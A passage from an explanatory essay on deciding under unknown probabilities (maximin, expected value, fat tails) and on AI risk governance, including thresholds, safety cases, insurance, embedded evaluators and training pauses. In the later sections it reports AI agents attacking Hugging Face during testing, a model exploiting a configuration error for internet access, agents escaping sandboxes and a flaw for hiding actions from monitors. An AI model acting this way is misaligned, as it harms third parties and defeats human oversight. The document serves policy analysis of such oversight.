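Building on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, Sunstein defends maximin under Knightian uncertainty, but only in some circumstances. Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is more sensible, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. In Gardiner's version, maximin is reasonable if there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains she gives up, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic.

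One objection Sunstein considers is that the argument is trivial, since anyone would accept a tiny loss to avoid a catastrophe. He largely agrees, but adds that the losses from real precautions are rarely so small. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice enormous gains in health, safety and income. A society that gave up a great deal to remove each of a thousand possible catastrophes might have nothing left to deal with harms that are 90% likely.

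Economists also object that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser knows the probabilities. If she doesn't know them, picking the safer gamble doesn't show that she would refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk. He concedes that the objection has force if she knows the probability lies in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

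Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, on the grounds that probabilities can be inferred from people's choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, which doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds. He takes more seriously the objection that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

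He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't sacrifice too much. In the worked example, the worst cases are −9,990 and 4, and caution gives up at most 6 units. The case for delay is good if society can easily do without those 6 units, but much weaker if they represent a cure for a common disease.

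### Delay has risks too

Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that precaution taken seriously would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". If delaying an AI system's release means that patients die of a disease it could have helped to cure, precaution counts against delay as well as release. Delaying release also may not remove the danger from the system itself, since OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

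Suppose that delay could also lead to a disaster costing 10,000, with probability $q$. The worst outcome is now −9,990 for release and −9,996 for delay. Under maximin, the choice switches to release because its worst outcome is 6 units better, even if $q$ is a thousand times smaller than $p$. Comparing expected values is more sensible. Release is then better only if $p - q$ is less than 6 in 10,000.

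Phillips-Robins (2022) adds in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that no policy can rule out a pandemic completely, so maximin can't help an official choose between imperfect precautions. He also criticises the usual reply that precaution should apply only to credible threats. Officials need at least a rough probability to decide which threats are credible, and he thinks they might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis.

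Defenders of precaution can reasonably reply to this last point that deciding a threat is credible requires only a judgement that its probability is above some level, whereas a full cost-benefit analysis needs an average over the whole range. They can also point out that, unlike extinction, a delay is reversible. This is a strong argument for a short delay during which researchers expect to learn something about $p$. It is weaker if the delay would be long, or if a less careful developer would release a similar system in the meantime.

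### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis has its own difficulty with extreme risks. In the example, the worst loss is 10,000. Suppose that losses a hundred times larger are also possible and only fifty times less likely, and that this pattern continues. Each larger disaster then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before:

| Largest loss included | Expected loss | Release is better if $p$ is below |
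|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10{,}000p$ | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | $30{,}000p$ | 2 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | $70{,}000p$ | 0.9 in 10,000 |

If the pattern never stopped, the expected loss would be infinite for any $p$ above zero. A distribution whose extreme events stay this likely has a "fat tail". If each larger loss were instead two hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected loss would never exceed $20{,}000p$.

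The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem is a similar result for climate change. One of its two assumptions is that the tail is fat. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they can't exclude a response far outside the likely range. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide has a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. A bell curve would then leave little chance of more than about six degrees, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten degrees could be above 1%.

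The other assumption is that an extra unit of income is worth more to people when they are poor. In one common formula, it is worth a hundred times as much to someone whose income has fallen by nine-tenths, and its value rises without limit as income approaches zero. If the probability of a fall in income declines too slowly as the size of the fall increases, the average value of an extra unit of future income becomes infinite. Society should then apparently give up almost everything it has today to reduce the risk.

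William Nordhaus, who developed a well-known economic model of climate change, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires a sufficiently fat tail and a value of income that rises without limit. The second condition implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, yet they accept small risks of death every day. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require governments to keep failing to respond as the evidence worsened.

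Nordhaus's objection to infinite values is persuasive, and an analyst can avoid them by putting a finite cost on human extinction. But the table shows that the answer then depends heavily on the cutoff she chooses. His point about governments responding in time is less reassuring for AI, because a sudden loss of control might leave them no time.

A remote possibility can dominate a decision even when its estimated cost is finite. Some scientists once suggested, for example, that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, which would make avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of it worth $600 million. Phillips-Robins recommends giving less weight to a calculation when its inputs are very uncertain and its claimed benefits are enormous.

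### What these arguments imply for AI

Phillips-Robins applies this to AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks. He wants US agencies to estimate costs and benefits even when the probabilities are unreliable, and to explain convincingly in words any result that depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* favors precaution and points out that Sunstein, whose work critics of AI regulation often cite, supports large safety margins against catastrophes of unknown probability.

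The legal scholar John McGinnis, one of those critics, argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk at all. He would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. But disagreement about a probability doesn't make it low. In the worked example, the benefit of release is certain and the experts' probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, yet most of the rules recommend delay. Waiting for better knowledge would be safer if the first clear evidence were likely to be a small accident.

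Sunstein's conclusion about AI is tentative, and he calls part of his essay a request for help from decision theorists. He thinks no simple rule can settle the hardest cases. He considers strong protective measures reasonable for AI, pandemics and climate change when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If society ends up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Excessive precautions are easier to accept when the burden is spread across many people than when it falls on patients waiting for a treatment.

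## Proposals for governing unprecedented AI risks

Developers need to know when they may train or release a model and when they have to stop, whichever decision rule a regulator prefers. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to decide this, and some require much more information about the risk than others.

| Proposal | What it needs | What happens if that is missing |
|---|---|---|
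| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | Developers rely on other evidence, such as test results |
| Capability threshold | Reliable tests of dangerous abilities | Developers can act as if the model had reached it |
| Safety case | Evidence for each claim in an argument | The argument has a gap, and the project should wait |
| Dark speculation | Detailed scenarios, each with a frequency and cost | Underwriters have to use their judgement |
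| Insurance | Frequency and cost of claims | Insurers charge more, cap payouts or refuse cover |
| Liability | Proof of who caused the harm | Victims bear the loss |

Developers can also release models in stages, admit outside evaluators, report incidents and pause training. None of these measures requires a probability.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. One is the American aviation limit, mentioned earlier, of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For a member of the public, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable"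 (ALARP). This usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

Most regulators seem to have borrowed their risk limits from other industries or countries, and few have calculated them from costs and benefits. The resulting limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion.

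A risk limit's scope matters as much as its number. US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total about the same. If an AI rule applied one limit separately to every attack scenario, a developer could pass by splitting a large risk into ten small ones. A limit on harm within twelve months could also miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

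Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide on their own whether a release goes ahead. They would first use risk thresholds to work out which abilities should trigger safeguards. Suppose a government decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Analysts expect ten groups a year to try such an attack with the model's help, and they estimate how much each level of ability would add:

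| What the model can do | Added chance of success per group | Added chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise textbooks | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Correct mistakes in a novice's plan | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Guide a novice through every step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The company would therefore set its capability threshold at the ability to correct a novice's mistakes, the point at which safeguards have to halve the risk. It could then test each new model for that ability without estimating the whole risk again. Test results are also uncertain, but much less so than risk estimates.

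Some of the conclusions hold even if the estimates are far off. A model that can guide a novice through every step exceeds the limit even if the analysts have overestimated the danger tenfold. But other conclusions depend on the assumptions. If only three groups a year would try, a model that corrects mistakes would add a risk of about 1 in 17,000 and need no extra safeguards. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose model exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

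At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define the thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of its risk. Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The laws described earlier don't set a maximum probability either.

A risk threshold also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate the probability of each step in an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily push the overall estimate below the threshold, although the company may still choose the assessors. They answer the objection that people will never agree on an acceptable risk of mass death by arguing that companies already make that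 choice, without stating it, whenever they release a model.

### Capability thresholds

The largest developers already use capability thresholds. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies that named dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and the safeguards each would require. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough. Testing typically takes place during training and before and after release. Senior managers may also be involved. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a Google DeepMind rule that internal governance bodies must approve the response when a model reaches an "alert threshold".

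OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law, but its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. In August 2026, early findings suggested that a model called Astra might reach that framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing the scaling of its latest models: these findings and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could act without knowing how likely a catastrophic cyberattack was, and before it had confirmed the finding about Astra.

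The main objection is that ability is only one part of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way may be too strict if attackers can't get hold of the model or their targets are well defended. Ziosi and colleagues add that tests of ability reveal little about harm to fundamental rights.

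Supporters of capability thresholds argue that companies can already test capabilities, and that a threshold derived from a risk model takes attackers and defences into account. These thresholds work fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, where a more capable model is plausibly more dangerous. Discrimination needs a different kind of limit, because a more capable model might well discriminate less.

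### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance and size of a harm. Marginal risk is the amount a model adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk for harms that also happen without AI, such as cyberattacks. They would express the increase as an amount rather than as a percentage of the baseline, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

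Developers don't agree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose the yearly chance of a devastating cyberattack is 1%, and a rule lets each new model add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If ten successive models each add 0.1 points, all ten pass, although together they double the risk to 2%. If the rule instead compared every model with the original 1%, the third would fail.

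A marginal risk limit for AI permits another small increase in risk with each new system. European transport rules avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each replacement keeps the risk level the same or lowers it. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

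Defenders of marginal risk as a measure can point out that if criminals already have equally good help, withholding one more model prevents little harm. That is reasonable for a single developer, but a regulator has to care about the total risk. The regulator could fix the baseline at a particular year and limit all the risk added since then, though, as with uplift, that baseline becomes harder to estimate over time.

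### Safety cases

A safety case makes the developer responsible for arguing that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. The developer divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

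The work that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has agreed to do at OpenAI shows what the smaller claims can look like. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four that Apollo will check, all of which concern whether a model might secretly work against its developer:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests don't provoke subversion.
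- Models haven't attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A reviewer who is 90% sure of each claim should be less sure that all four are true. If her doubts are unrelated, her confidence in the whole set is 66%; otherwise it could be as low as 60%. But the argument may not need every claim, because if monitors can detect the reasoning, the company might stop an attempt even if the other three are false.

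A safety case requires the developer to supply evidence for any untested claim. With a capability threshold, by contrast, a model normally counts as below the threshold until a test shows otherwise, so a company that tests badly may carry on.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the evidence for a training run has to come from earlier models and from the barriers around the run.

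Anthropic's 2025 policy included an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

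Critics can object that developers are arguing for their own products and may look mainly for supporting evidence. A written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to attack, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to check a company's risk estimates. But outsiders can challenge those claims only if they see the argument. OpenAI's post names two reviewers, an advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and both belong to the organisation.

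### Dark speculation

A safety case can't address a danger that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Their "dark speculation" is meant to help people imagine events in the third group before they happen.

As the previous section explained, one team writes the scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate their frequency and cost. An agency then adds each result to its overall estimate, publishes it with the scenario, and commissions the next one. The arithmetic comes from insurance. If $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes in $t$ years and $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th one, the total loss is

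$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i.$$

If catastrophes happen at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year and cost $\xi$ on average, and the cost doesn't depend on how often they happen, the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ a year. Three invented scenarios show how the estimates add up:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts in several cities | 1 in 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
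| Failure of a payment network | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | $200 million |

The total is $270 million a year. An analyst who looked only at past events would count none of it. Carpenter and colleagues also consider a less extreme case, in which an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically still counts a share $\pi$ of the imagined risk. Her estimate is then too low by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$. If $\pi$ is 10%, she misses $243 million a year.

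This doesn't prove that speculation brings anyone closer to the truth. The model measures her error against the underwriters' estimates and assumes that the underwriters' errors in pricing losses average out to zero. If the true chance of the epidemic is 1 in 100,000, the correct total is $90 million, and the underwriters' figure is three times too high. The total also omits catastrophes that no one has imagined yet.

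Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They treat catastrophes as independent, whereas one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. They also note that an AI system working against its developers might choose a method that nobody had written about, and suggest keeping some scenarios secret for that reason.

The precedent for this proposal is an exercise in which a US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta, counting property damage, interrupted business and injured workers' medical bills. The insurers assumed the explosion had happened and did not have to estimate how likely it was. The exercise therefore supports the idea that underwriters can price an unprecedented event, but leaves open whether they can estimate its frequency.

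Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can judge a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low probability. A detailed story can also be useful even if the underwriters misprice it. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. The steps in the story suggest ways to intervene, such as monitoring requests to the model and checking laboratories for missing supplies.

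The idea remains a proposal for AI, although similar exercises exist on a small scale in other fields. One objection is that nobody can check the underwriters' figures. Carpenter and colleagues answer that the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. A trial could show whether the scenarios help identify new safeguards, but it would take a very long time to show whether a figure of 1 in 10,000 was right.

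### Insurance and liability

If underwriters can price the risk of AI disasters, they can sell insurance against them. A developer that cut its expected claims from $20 million to $10 million a year might then get a lower premium. Carpenter and colleagues note that some companies have already entered the market for AI insurance.

Private insurance would probably fall well short of the losses in the worst cases. The United States has dealt with this problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share roughly the next $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide who pays. The same arrangement for AI would leave more than 98% of a $1 trillion disaster uncovered. If only five developers shared the $16 billion, each would owe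 over $3 billion.

Governments can cover some of the losses that are too large for private insurers. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, so the US government agreed to pay part of the largest losses. It now covers 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a program-wide cap of $100 billion a year. A similar guarantee would make AI insurance easier to buy, but it would also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters unless the government charged for the guarantee or required safeguards in return.

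Liability doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability in advance, because a court considers the harm after it happens. The victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is difficult if a criminal used several AI models and a search engine. Even a successful claim can't recover more than the developer is worth.

As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident could have become an uninsurable catastrophe, courts award extra damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $100 million, so the court could add that amount to the ordinary damages. The developer would then have a reason to prevent disasters it could never pay for. But the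 court would need to know the 1 in 10,000 figure, and numbers of this kind are missing. The court would at least have an incident to examine, which a regulator does not have before a release.

Courts can hold a company responsible for what it builds on someone else's model. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk thresholds are especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no such company to hold accountable.

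### Staged release and outside evaluators

A developer that releases a model in stages gives it to a few people first and to more people only if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI's reviews before internal and public use follow this approach, and in 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Staged release works best for harms that appear quickly and that the developer can stop. If the model is free to download, the developer can't take back the copies. Even if a trial with 3,000 users has no serious incident, the model could still harm 1 user in 1,000, by the rule of three.

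Outside evaluators can find problems that staff have missed or have reasons to ignore. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's October arrangement. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

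| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | No company veto, but it may ask to remove narrow categories such as customer data | The company may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

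Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Evaluators' independence is another problem. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator,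 but it is voluntary.

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

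Anthropic compares its decision to give independent researchers employee-level access with regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He is probably right about a full audit, but a small team can still find serious faults. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

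### Incident reports and pauses

Incident reports can supply some of the numbers that the other proposals lack. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm as well as disasters. Some laws now require reports of serious incidents, and companies can disclose more than these laws require. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since the Hugging Face attack. It also disclosed a flaw that its agents had found in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in popular web software, so that other organisations could protect themselves.

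A company may be reluctant to report mistakes that could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. Aviation partly addresses this problem through confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system for AI could encourage engineers to report near misses, although it shouldn't protect companies that knowingly took serious risks.

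A pause gives a developer time to repair a known problem or investigate an unknown one. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models intended for release. The company said it wanted enough time to meet its own standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

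OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models altogether. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

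The usual objection to a pause is that competitors keep working, so a careful company loses ground and the overall danger may hardly fall. Altman responded in August by calling for industry-wide safety standards. The September pause shows that even a short stop can be worthwhile if the company uses it to look for faults. Knowing when to end a pause is harder when nobody can measure the risk, because there may be no particular fault to repair.

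In both cases, OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It told METR and Redwood that it had also repaired every weakness from their pilot review that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a decision to resume training if independent evaluators had checked the repairs first.
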